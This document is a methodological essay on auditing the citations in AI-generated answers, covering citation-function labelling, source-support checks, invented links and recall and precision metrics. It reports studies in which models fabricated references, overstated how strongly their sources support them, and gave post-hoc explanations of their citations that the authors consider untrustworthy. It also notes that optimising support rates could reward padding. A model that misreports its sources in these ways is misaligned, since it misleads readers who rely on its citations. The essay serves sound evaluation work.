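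Vodička, Šmíd and colleagues report the newest result on ACL-ARC in *Large Language Models for Citation Function Classification* (LREC, May 2026). They compared five models and got the best macro F1, 73.3%, from Falcon 7B after training it on labelled citations. They call this a new record for the dataset, but Koloveas and colleagues list earlier scores of 75.6% and 76.5% without saying which kind of F1 they are, so the record is doubtful.

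Such small differences may not mean much. *Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Citation Classification via Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses a version of ACL-ARC with 284 citations in its test set. If the test set has the same mix of categories as the whole dataset, the two rarest categories have about ten citations each. One more correct answer in a category of ten raises its recall by ten percentage points, and macro F1 gives that category as much weight as the background category.

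Vodička and colleagues also introduced AC3, a dataset with seven categories that separate neutral acknowledgment from criticism, compliments and contradiction. It comes in four versions that give the labeller different amounts of context. These versions could help an auditor choose how much text to show the labeller, though the citations in AC3 come from scientific papers.

All these models are small and well behind the best of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. But in *LLMs in Citation Intent Classification*, Fogelson, Thompson and Trišović (2025) found "striking disagreement" even among leading systems. They needed proprietary models for sufficient accuracy, and they warn that companies can change such models without notice. An auditor who uses one should record its exact version and relabel a fixed sample whenever it changes.

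Disagreement between human labellers also limits what a model's score can show. *BAIT* treats the agreement between careful human labellers as the practical upper limit for a model. A model that matched one person's labels perfectly would have learned that person's habits as well as the categories.

### The categories that labellers confuse

The hardest distinction is between a citation that backs a claim and one that only gives background. Liu and colleagues had two model judges label the same sentences as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. In 92% of the cases where the judges disagreed, one had chosen "mentioning".

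Nishikawa and Koshiba found similar confusion when they had GPT-3.5 label citations using the human labellers' categories. With one prompt, it called 22 of 30 evidence citations background and 16 of 128 background citations evidence. It identified none of the citations made for comparison, criticism or use. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the experiment has two lessons for writing instructions for a newer model.

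A model judge's consistency is a poor sign of its accuracy. With one prompt, GPT-3.5 gave the same label twice for 173 of 181 citations, a kappa of 0.86, while the kappa between the human labellers was 0.29. But only 113 of GPT-3.5's labels (62%) were correct, and labelling every citation "background" would have been correct 71% of the time.

The second is that the name of one category can affect how a model uses the others. Nishikawa and Koshiba reduced the choices to background, evidence and a third category for everything else. The model labelled 63 of the 128 background citations as evidence when the third category was called "Other", and 113 when it was called "Pending". Newer models may be less sensitive to such changes, but an auditor should test the exact wording of the sheet before using it on a large scale.

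Better category descriptions may help more than longer instructions. Samsonau reports that when a model confused two categories, the best remedy was to state the difference between them rather than add examples. For instance, a definition citation explains what a concept means, while an attribution citation names who created it. Koloveas and colleagues, however, found that one example per category raised the F1 on ACL-ARC from 50% to 60% for a model without further training. The case for including examples is stronger, because Samsonau gives no accuracy figures for his function labels.

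It's also unclear whether a model should reason at length before choosing a label. Larsen and Jurowetzki, in *Using reasoning for citation context classification*, consider existing accuracy too low for large-scale use and propose testing whether reasoning models do better. Samsonau switched reasoning off for classification because it led his model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, to choose the wrong category, though a larger model might not have this problem.

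Another mistake is to label a citation as criticism when the text criticizes a practice rather than the cited source. GPT-3.5 gave this label to a passage in which the authors say that a use of mapping technology reinforces existing inequalities, but they cite the earlier paper only as background on that use. An AI answer about a drug's dangers could easily mislead a labeller in the same way. The label "criticism" should apply only when the answer disputes the source.

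For an audit of AI answers, confusing evidence with background is the more serious problem, because a source mislabelled as background can escape a strict check. The sheet's rule of choosing evidence in doubtful cases can also apply when two labellers disagree over these labels and nobody is available to decide.

### Refilling 64,000 missing sentences

In a September 2026 study, Liu and colleagues removed citing sentences from 1,746 language-processing papers and asked six models to fill the 63,944 gaps. They gave each model the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works the human authors cited.

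Each model had to return that number of real papers, a sentence citing them, a label for that citation's function, and a confidence level. All the papers were published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the missing sentences.

The judge, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, labelled the human sentence and each replacement in a separate session, using the same instructions each time. The table gives the judge's labels, the models' own labels, and the share of references that Liu and colleagues could match to a record in a bibliographic database.

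| Writer | Supporting, according to the judge | Contrasting, according to the judge | Supporting, according to the writer | References matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 21% | 19% | not asked | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 14% | 67% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39% | 14% | 59% | 54.6% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 38% | 11% | 75% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | between 21% and 41% | 17% | 54% | 81.9% |
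| Llama-4-Maverick | between 21% and 41% | 11% | 47% | 71.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 20% | 13% | 28% | 47.6% |

The remaining 60% of human citations were mentioning. Besides being less critical, all the models except Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote more supporting citations than the human authors did. When the human sentence was contrasting, the replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. In 12.5% to 31% of cases it was supporting, meaning the model endorsed something where the human authors had objected. The opposite change, from supporting to contrasting, occurred in 4% to 8% of cases. Labelling errors must account for some of these changes, but probably not most, since the two judges rarely disagreed about supporting versus contrasting.

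To check the judge, three people labelled 90 of the original sentences, 30 from each category, without seeing its labels. The judge agreed with their majority on 73%, a kappa of 0.60, which is right on the usual threshold for acceptable agreement. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, managed only 60% and a kappa of 0.39. An auditor should therefore not assume that any recent model will do as a judge. (The paper's limitations section still describes the labels as unvalidated, which this check contradicts.)

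The three people also labelled the 77 available GPT-5.1 replacements, because a model judge might read machine prose as more approving than it is. By majority vote, they labelled 37% of the original sentences and 55% of the replacements as supporting. The share they labelled contrasting fell from 26% to 18%. The first judge agreed with them slightly less on the machine text (kappa 0.51), but in a sample this small the difference could be chance. The shift towards approval appears to be real, at least for GPT-5.1. The exact percentages in the table are less certain, because the human majority gave a different label to a third of the sentences that the judge called contrasting.

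Liu and colleagues tested whether the models criticized less because they knew too little about the paper they were writing for. A model that sees only two sentences may not know which rival methods the paper's authors want to beat. For 600 gaps, they gave GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph, and then the paper's abstract as well, but contrasting citations stayed at 10% to 11%.

Two limits of the study matter for audits. All six models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and some were already old when Liu and colleagues tested them. In the main experiment, the models also had to cite from memory, without retrieved sources. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search in a smaller test of 599 gaps, its share of supporting citations went from 40% to 44%, and its share of contrasting citations stayed near 10%. That suggests search alone doesn't restore the missing criticism, but the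 test covered only one model, and the weaker judge labelled the citations.

Filling a gap in someone else's paper also differs from answering a user's question. The share of citations in each category in human-written papers is not a suitable standard for a chatbot, because a chatbot has no method of its own to defend against competing ones.

### Asking a model why it cited something

The gap between the models' own labels and the judge's is more useful to an auditor than the shares themselves. Claude-3.5-Haiku labeled 75% of its citations as supporting, while the judge labeled 38% that way, so the judge rejected at least about half of the model's supporting labels. For GPT-5.1, the minimum is about two in five. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the smallest gap, with 28% by its own labels and 20% by the judge's.

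The judge also makes mistakes, so its labels don't settle the disagreement. But on the small sample of GPT-5.1's replacements, it labeled 56% as supporting, compared with 55% for the human majority, so it doesn't seem to have been unusually strict. Liu and colleagues don't report GPT-5.1's own labels for that sample.

Part of the gap may come from the instructions, because the models and the judge received slightly different definitions. The judge's definition of "supporting" required alignment with the citing paper's "claims or approach", while the models' definition only required alignment with the citing paper. The judge's definition of "mentioning" also covered any citation without clear support or contrast. A model might reasonably have taken "supporting" to mean that the source backs the new sentence, and would then label most of its citations supporting.

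However, many of those sources did not exist. Claude-3.5-Haiku labeled 75% of its citations as supporting, but 60.5% of its references had no match in the database, so at least 35% of its citations were both labeled as supporting and unmatched. In a sample of 100 of its unmatched references, 73 were fabricated and 24 were real works with a garbled title.

The order of the output also matters. Liu and colleagues asked each model for the papers first, then the sentence, then the label, in a field called "motivation". A language model writes from left to right, so the label was closer to a description of a citation the model had already written. It could not have guided the choice of papers unless the model had in some way settled on it beforehand.

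When an auditor asks a chatbot after it has answered why it cited a page, the reply is also newly generated text. It may include the phrase "provided the key evidence" because that sounds like a good reason to cite something, whether or not the page contains the evidence or affected the answer. Liu and colleagues tested only whether such labels match the role visible in the text, not whether the source supported the answer or was used to produce it. But if a model describes the visible role badly, an auditor has little reason to trust its account of support or use.

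An auditor can still prompt the model for its reason for citing a source, provided the answer goes in its own column and never replaces a label from someone who did not write the citation. The stated reason can help the auditor decide what to check first. For example, a source that the model labels as main evidence and an outside labeller labels as background should be checked early. The auditor should never skip a source because the model labels it as unimportant, since the model's output would then determine which of its citations are checked.

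### Function labels in AI-written reports

Few studies seem to have labelled the function of citations in complete AI answers, and inconsistent terminology makes them hard to find. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, for example, "citation classification" means deciding which citations belong to which sentence. The paper also uses a test of whether a sentence needs a citation, which resembles the sheet's "no role" label but applies to the sentence rather than the citation.

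*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* applies bibliometric methods to reports from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI. The paper counts references and citations without sorting them by role. Asta does tag claims "LLM memory" when it finds no relevant passage, so readers can see where the model relied on its training, at least by the system's own account.

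*Improving Attributed Long-form Question Answering with Intent Awareness* (2026) comes closest to what an auditor wants. Zhao, Naik and colleagues had models write scientific reports from retrieved papers and label each citation's function with one of ACL-ARC's six categories and a short explanation. The table compares the results for three models with the human-written papers in ACL-ARC.

| Function | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human-written papers |
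|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 28% | 30% | 21% | 52% |
| Use | 40% | 56% | 47% | 19% |
| Comparison or contrast | 5% | 5% | 4% | 18% |
| Extension | 7% | 1% | 13% | 4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models compare sources too rarely. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding about contrasting citations, although the human figures come from research papers, where there is more reason to compare methods than in a report answering a question.

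The figures for use are harder to believe. In ACL-ARC, "use" means that the citing authors used data or methods from the cited work. Summarizing retrieved papers seldom involves running their methods or analysing their data. The models may have applied "uses" whenever a sentence used information from the source, which would make nearly any citation qualify. Claude Opus 4.1 also labelled 13% of its citations as extending the cited work, which seems implausibly often for a literature summary. The models assigned these labels themselves, and Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with an outside labeller.

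Asking for the labels may still improve the citations. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. On one benchmark, it rose from 90% to 95% for Claude when the prompt asked for the purpose of each paragraph and citation, but on another it fell from 39% to 27% for o3. The model writes the label after the citing sentence but before the citation, so the label could affect which source it chooses, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Asking for labels can have this effect even if the labels are inaccurate.

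Zhao and colleagues also showed the labels to readers. Twenty participants read 71 reports on questions of their own, some with the labels and some without. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they knew what they would learn from opening a cited paper. The average was 4.46 with the labels and 3.62 without. One participant said that the labels helped in judging quickly "whether the citation was central to the argument". The study did not test whether the papers contained what participants expected. If the models overstate the role of their sources, as those in Liu and colleagues' study did, the labels could give readers unwarranted confidence and even less reason to open the link.

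## Checking whether the source supports the statement

After labeling the function of every citation, the auditor can open the links. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific statement, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A list of links addresses only the first question, and sometimes it includes sources that don't exist.

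To check support, the auditor splits the answer into statements, opens each source, finds the relevant passage and decides how much of the statement the passage supports. Researchers do these steps differently, and their choices can change the result as much as the choice of chatbot does.

### Splitting the answer and matching the citations

A sentence can make several statements, and a source may support only some of them. In a test of clinical answers reported in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should receive counselling about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from the twelfth week, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). That sentence gives a dose, a starting date and a purpose, each of which the source may or may not support.

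Zhang and colleagues judged each sentence as a whole, while *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) splits answers into "atomic" claims that each state one fact. The aspirin sentence counts as one partly supported statement under the first method, and as two supported claims and one unsupported claim under the second. Splitting suits an audit because it shows exactly which claim lacks support, though it gives long sentences more weight in the average.

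Each piece has to keep the conditions of the original sentence. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, requires its judge to preserve every qualification, date, scale and denominator. For example, shortening "the drug helped 30% of patients over 65" to "the drug helped 30% of patients" changes the statement.

The auditor must also decide which citation belongs to which statement. Zhang and colleagues applied each citation only to the nearest preceding sentence that made a claim. The looser annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* have annotators look at earlier sentences, the surrounding paragraph and any list of sources at the end.

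Chatbots often cite the right source in the wrong place. In *Characterizing Web Search*, the citation directly after a claim supported it for 30% to 46% of all claims, but a substantial share of claims had support only from a source cited elsewhere in the same answer. A reader who follows the nearest link will not find that support. The auditor should therefore judge each statement against its own citation and note separately whether another cited source supports it. *CompareDR* similarly forbids using extra sources to improve the verdict on the original citation.

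### Opening the source

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models and agents gave in reply to 100 research questions. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links failed. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the page as real but gone if the archive had a copy, and the link as invented if it didn't.

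By this test, the models invented 3% to 13% of their links. The deep research agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 13.3%. OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5%, so long research doesn't necessarily produce more invented links.

Gaps in the archive inflate the rates that Rao and colleagues call lower bounds, because a real page that was never archived counts as invented. *Characterizing Web Search* uses the same scheme and finds that only 1% to 2% of citations are invented. Some of these were links that a search had returned. A search engine seldom returns a page that never existed, so at least some were probably real pages missing from the archive.

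Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking their own links, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. Developers can automate this check, so the more lasting problem is working links to pages that don't support the statement.

A script that opens links will also run into pages that block automated visitors. In a second experiment by Rao and colleagues, covering 32 academic and professional fields, 7% to 17% of links led to such pages, mostly on academic publishers' sites. When opened in a real browser, 99.7% of blocked pages were live. An audit sheet therefore needs a verdict of "could not check", which the auditor should never count as "no support". A person can often open these pages by hand.

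### Finding the passage

An AI answer may reword its source, so searching a page for the statement's exact words often fails. The guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* recommend searching for paraphrases of the key terms. The auditor should copy the best passage into the sheet so that a second person can check the verdict without repeating the search.

The result of an audit can depend on how much of the source the auditor reads. Zhang and colleagues gave fourteen models sections from four clinical guidelines and 222 questions answerable from the guidelines. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

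Zhang and colleagues then had another model look for the missing evidence in everything Claude Opus 5 had read. This raised the share of Claude's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the shortfall came from quoting too little, rather than from writing things the guidelines did not contain.

The lower figure measures what a hurried reader can confirm from the quotation, and the higher one measures what the material could prove. An auditor can use either standard but has to state which. For answers that link to whole pages, the whole page is the natural standard.

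### Full, partial and no support

A passage supports a statement if it entails the statement, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the statement, without adding facts from elsewhere. Computer scientists call testing for entailment "natural language inference", and have trained models to sort pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neither.

A passage partially supports a statement when it entails some but not all of it. The guideline passage that Claude Opus 5 quoted for its aspirin sentence recommends counselling about the benefits of 81 mg of aspirin a day for reducing the risk of pre-eclampsia, but it gives no starting date. The second version in the table is close to what the model wrote, and the others are invented for comparison.

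| Statement | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her doctor should tell her about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. | Full | The passage contains every point. |
| Her doctor should tell her about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from the twelfth week, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. | Partial | The passage does not mention the twelfth week. |
| She must take 81 mg of aspirin a day to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. | Partial | The passage recommends counselling, which leaves the decision to her. |
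| Her doctor should tell her about taking 150 mg of aspirin a day to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. | None (contradicted) | The passage gives a different dose. |
| Pre-eclampsia is more common in first pregnancies. | None | The passage does not discuss this. |

Even the first verdict depends on the surrounding text. The quotation starts in the middle of a sentence and omits which patients the recommendation covers. If the recommendation covers only women with high blood pressure and this patient's is normal, it does not apply to her.

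Added details are by far the most common reason for partial support. Of the 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 that their quotations only partly supported, 347 added something the quotation did not contain, 40 made a recommendation stronger than the source did, nine extended a recommendation to more people, and five turned an association into a cause. Readers have trouble noticing added details because details such as exact numbers make a sentence look better researched.

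Two sources can support a statement together when neither does so alone. In the Mont Blanc example, the height in feet follows from combining the page that gives the height with the page that gives the conversion factor. *CompareDR* accepts such joint evidence, but does not let the judge supply a missing premise. If the answer cited no page for the conversion, most auditors would reasonably let the arithmetic pass. They should write down such exceptions, since people may disagree about what is common knowledge and what needs to be in the source.

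Support also differs from truth. Google's AI search summary once gave the Bob Marley Museum's opening year as 1987 instead of 1986, after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed with one another. If one of those pages gives 1987, it fully supports a false statement. A true statement can also cite a source that doesn't support it. An auditor who finds that a statement is false should record this in a separate column and leave the support verdict unchanged.

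### How often AI answers have support

SourceCheckup, published by Wu and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2025, uses a model judge to compare answers to medical questions with the web sources they cite. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that the sources did not fully support half or more of the responses. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that this happened even with models that retrieved documents and gave valid links.

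The same result sounds worse when reported per answer than per statement, because one unsupported statement fails the whole answer. If sources support 90% of a chatbot's statements and errors occur independently, an answer with seven statements would be fully supported only 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

The AI company Oumi, at the request of the *New York Times*, measured how often Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, were correct and how often the cited sources supported their claims. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. GPT-5 judged whether each overview gave the right answer, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited text supported each claim.

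Oumi could assess 1,609 of the overviews that Gemini 3 wrote, and 91% of those were correct. 39% were correct and fully supported, while 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. The sources supported 67% of the individual claims.

Oumi had run the same test a few months earlier, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews. For the 158 questions with usable results in both rounds, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94%. The share that were correct but lacked full support also rose, from 37% to 56%, so the newer model's answers were harder to verify.

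According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, a Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb answers that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google prefers.

Errors in SimpleQA could distort the 91% but not the 67%, because HallOumi++ compared claims with the cited text, not the answer key. The point that SimpleQA differs from ordinary searches is stronger, because it includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary test. Support may well be better for everyday questions.

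Google could also have objected that many AI Overview citations link to a particular fragment of a page, and Oumi checked only the fragments. Oumi therefore counted a claim as unsupported even if the support was two paragraphs further down. As with the clinical quotations, some of the missing support may have been nearby. The drop between the two versions could even mean that Gemini 3 picks shorter fragments, but Webb gives no fragment lengths to test this.

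Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports a newer analysis of AI Overviews in which about one claim in nine lacked support, compared with Oumi's one in three. Google may have improved the product in the meantime, but a different set of questions or a more lenient judge could also explain the gap, so neither number should serve as the general error rate of AI Overviews.

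Deep research agents do not necessarily cite better. DeepTRACE, a 2025 audit, measured their citation accuracy at between 40% and 80%. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models with web search and checked each citation. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The share of citations whose page supported the facts in the sentence was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

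A page on the right topic can contradict the answer that cites it. The Decoder describes a Google search in which the overview stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it had found the Hall's website, which lists him as a member. A check for relevance alone would have passed this citation.

More searching seemed to make the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues tested two models with limits of 2 to 150 tool calls, such as web searches. As the limit rose, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of links still worked at every setting. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they combine too many sources.

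However, their strict scoring could explain part of the fall. The fact check gives no partial credit, and it fails a citation when the judge is uncertain. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it belongs only to the last one. It also judges each source alone, so a statement that combines two pages, such as the height of Mont Blanc in feet, could fail twice, once for each page. If more searching leads to denser reports that combine more sources, these rules would lower the score even if the model didn't make more mistakes.

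In all these studies, researchers chose the questions given to the models. *Characterizing Web Search* also uses chat histories donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any page the chatbot cited or found. ChatGPT's unsupported claims also scored lower for factual accuracy (2.84) than its claims supported by the citation next to them (3.47). Unsupported statements are therefore worth checking for truth as well, though some will be correct.

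### Can a model do the checking?

Most of these figures come from model judges, because reading thousands of web pages would take people too long. The table shows how researchers compared the judges' decisions with people's. It includes *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which classifies the citation failures of search-based chatbots, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026), which audits claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro made about YouTube videos.

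| Study | Judge | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70 claims, two people | kappa 0.81 and 0.86 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o mini | 200 samples for each of five tasks, three people | kappa 0.79 to 0.88 |
| *Characterizing Web Search* | A small model from each chatbot's developer | Random sample | 93% agreement |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | 102 and 101 claims, one person each | 80% to 95% agreement |
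| Webb | HallOumi++ | 25 correct overviews | 0% false positives, about 3% false negatives |
| Onweller and colleagues | Model not named | 50 to 100 judgments | No agreement figure |

These results are far better than those for citation function, where the judge that Liu and colleagues used reached a kappa of 0.60. The two people who checked Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the model (kappa 0.85), although both had co-written the paper. Deciding whether a passage contains a fact seems to be easier than deciding what a citation is for.

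Even when judges agree on most claims, the error rate can remain very uncertain. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave three judges the same instructions and the same 11,943 pairs of claims and videos. The judges looked for support in each video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge. For an auditor using only one judge, the choice of judge could have changed the reported rate by a factor of five.

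Most of that gap came from claims that went slightly further than the video, which GPT-5.2 rejected more often than the other judges did. In one of the human samples, it rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted. Grok 4.1 Fast made the opposite mistake more often. In the same sample, it accepted 14 claims that the annotator rejected and rejected six that the annotator accepted.

People also find this boundary difficult. When two annotators labelled 49 of the video claims to test the instructions, they agreed on 88%. A sensible audit would have a model find passages and propose verdicts, and a person review every partial verdict and a random sample of the full ones. The sample matters because a lenient model's mistakes will be among the full verdicts.

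### How often human authors get it wrong

Human authors also cite sources that do not support their statements. Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that reference numbers in medical writing may be "no more than the trappings of credibility" (quoted in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*). Researchers have since measured how often cited sources fail to support the statements they are cited for. They call this quotation error, although the citing author usually paraphrases the source.

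In these studies, a major error means that the source contradicts the statement, does not support it or is unrelated to it. One author made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. A minor error is a factual mistake that leaves the main point intact, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references had some error and 11.9% had a major one. An update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. It puts the total error rate at 16.9%, with 8.0% major and 7.8% minor errors.

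The error rate fell between the two reviews because the counting method changed, not because authors became more careful. An article may cite the same reference several times, and some studies report only how many references they checked. The update estimated the number of citations in those studies, which made the denominator larger and the error rate lower. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the 28 older studies, the total error rate was 17.0%. They found no sign of improvement over about four decades.

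The raters in these studies agreed well overall, with an average kappa of 0.73 where researchers reported one. But the only study in the 2015 review that reported agreement on minor errors separately found a kappa of just 0.26. Like model judges, human raters are least reliable when distinguishing a slight overstatement from an acceptable summary.

Few of the AI rates can be compared fairly with these. SourceCheckup's main result concerns whole answers, which fail more easily than single statements. Oumi checked fragments, and Onweller and colleagues counted doubtful cases as failures. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a claim could fail because the quotation was too short, even if the guideline supported the claim.

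The video audit is the closest comparison, because its judges checked one claim at a time against the full text of one source and counted overstatements as well as contradictions. Its error rates ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on how strict the judge was, while the human rate for major and minor errors together is about 16%. On this evidence, an AI system could make fewer errors than medical authors or slightly more. The audit also covered only one model and only YouTube videos, and more than a third of the claims were unrelated to medicine.

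### Empty references

A reference is empty if it points to a paper that only cites another paper for the statement. For example, an author may cite a review article for how common a disease is, although the number comes from a survey that the review cites. Baethge and Jergas count similar cases, which they call secondary quotations, and estimate from 18 studies that these make up 5.3% of quotations in medicine. Results vary so widely between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 1% to 36%.

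Many researchers treat these references as errors. Readers can't find the original claim in the cited paper, the people who produced the data get no credit, and secondary quotations are often wrong.

AI answers often cite news articles, encyclopedia entries and blog posts, which tend to report other people's findings. The support check doesn't detect that a source is secondhand, because a page that repeats a claim supports it as well as the original does. For example, The Decoder's article on Oumi's study reports that 37% of *correct* answers lacked full support with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. In Oumi's own chart, these are shares of all 158 overviews, including the wrong ones. As shares of the correct overviews, they would be about 42% and 60%. A chatbot that repeated The Decoder's sentence and linked to the article would pass the support check even though the percentages are wrong.

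An auditor can mark such sources as second-hand without changing the support verdict. Following the reference back to the original is worth the time for statements that answer the user's question, and especially for numbers, but seldom for background statements.

### A supported statement may still be trivial

A support rate gives every statement the same weight. Suppose the answer about Mont Blanc makes four statements: the height in metres, the conversion into feet, the date of the first ascent, and the outdated figure in the guidebook. The answer scores 75% whether the only unsupported statement is the height in metres or the date of the first ascent. The missing support for the height is more serious because the user asked for the height.

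Extra material can hide the failure, as with the well-cited title in the answer about Gabby's coma. Six more sentences about glaciers and cable cars, each with a good source, would raise the first answer's score from 75% to 90%. It would then look better than a short answer that supported the height but got one date wrong. A developer who trains a model to raise its average support rate could unintentionally encourage this padding.

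The function labels let the auditor calculate the support rate separately for evidence citations. The first answer then scores 0% and the second 100%, regardless of how many sentences about cable cars each contains. A typical answer has so few evidence citations that raw counts are clearer than percentages.

In a 2020 study of papers by human authors, Baethge rated how much each wrong quotation mattered to the message of the paper that contained it. About 21% were of high importance, 74% were intermediate, and 5% were negligible. No comparable figures seem to exist for AI answers. A chatbot can easily add any number of correct but unnecessary facts to an answer.

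## Finding sources the answer could do without

Unnecessary sources are easier to count than unnecessary facts. When Moravcsik and Murugesan labelled references redundant in 1975, they had to notice themselves that several made the same point. An auditor who has already checked which sources support each statement can calculate which ones are redundant.

### An invented answer in two tables

Suppose a user asks how far a certain electric bicycle goes on one charge and what charging it costs. A chatbot lists five sources and writes six statements. The sources are:

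- A, the manufacturer's press release, which gives a range of 120 km, a battery capacity of 0.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a charging time of four hours
- B, a news article that repeats these three figures
- C, a cycling magazine's road test, which measured a range of 118 km in summer and 85 km in frost
- D, an energy regulator's page, which puts the price of electricity at 30 cents per kWh
- E, a shop's product page, which also repeats the manufacturer's three figures

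The first table records which sources each statement cites.

| Statement | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bicycle goes about 120 km on a full charge. | cited | cited | cited | | |
| 2. Its battery holds 0.6 kWh. | | cited | | | |
| 3. A full charge costs about 18 cents. | | cited | | cited | |
| 4. The range is shorter in cold weather. | cited | | | | |
| 5. Charging takes four hours. | cited | | | cited | |
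| 6. The battery lasts about ten years. | | | cited | | |

The second table records which sources support each statement, whether or not the answer cites them there.

| Statement | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Range | full | full | full | | full |
| 2. Capacity | full | full | | | full |
| 3. Cost | partial | partial | | partial | partial |
| 4. Cold weather | | | full | | |
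| 5. Charging time | full | full | | | full |
| 6. Lifespan | | | | | |

No source gives the cost of a charge. A, B and E each give the capacity and D gives the price, so working out the cost requires D and any one of the other three.

### Citation recall and precision

Comparing the tables gives two common measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human raters checked four search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and found a recall of 51.5% and a precision of 74.5%.

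Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures for a benchmark called ALCE. A statement's recall is 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined into a single text, entail it, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.

Precision is the average score of all the citations, each of which scores 1 or 0. A citation scores 0 if its statement has a recall of 0 or if the citation is "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if the source does not support the statement on its own and the other cited sources still support the statement without it.

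| Statement | Recall | Precise citations | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 | Each source supports the statement alone. |
| 2 | 1 | 1 of 1 | B supports it. |
| 3 | 1 | 2 of 2 | B and D support it together, and removing either breaks the support. |
| 4 | 0 | 0 of 1 | A does not mention cold weather. |
| 5 | 1 | 1 of 2 | A supports it alone. D does not, and the support survives without D. |
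| 6 | 0 | 0 of 1 | C does not mention the battery's lifespan. |

Recall is therefore 4/6, or 67%, and precision is 7/10, or 70%. Statement 4 fails even though C supports it, because the answer cites A there.

ALCE precision detects the irrelevant citation of D in statement 5 but not the repetition in statement 1, where B scores 1 even though it adds nothing to A. Gao and colleagues chose this deliberately. They note that human writers often cite redundant sources to make a claim more credible, and that readers may appreciate several citations for something as important as medical advice.

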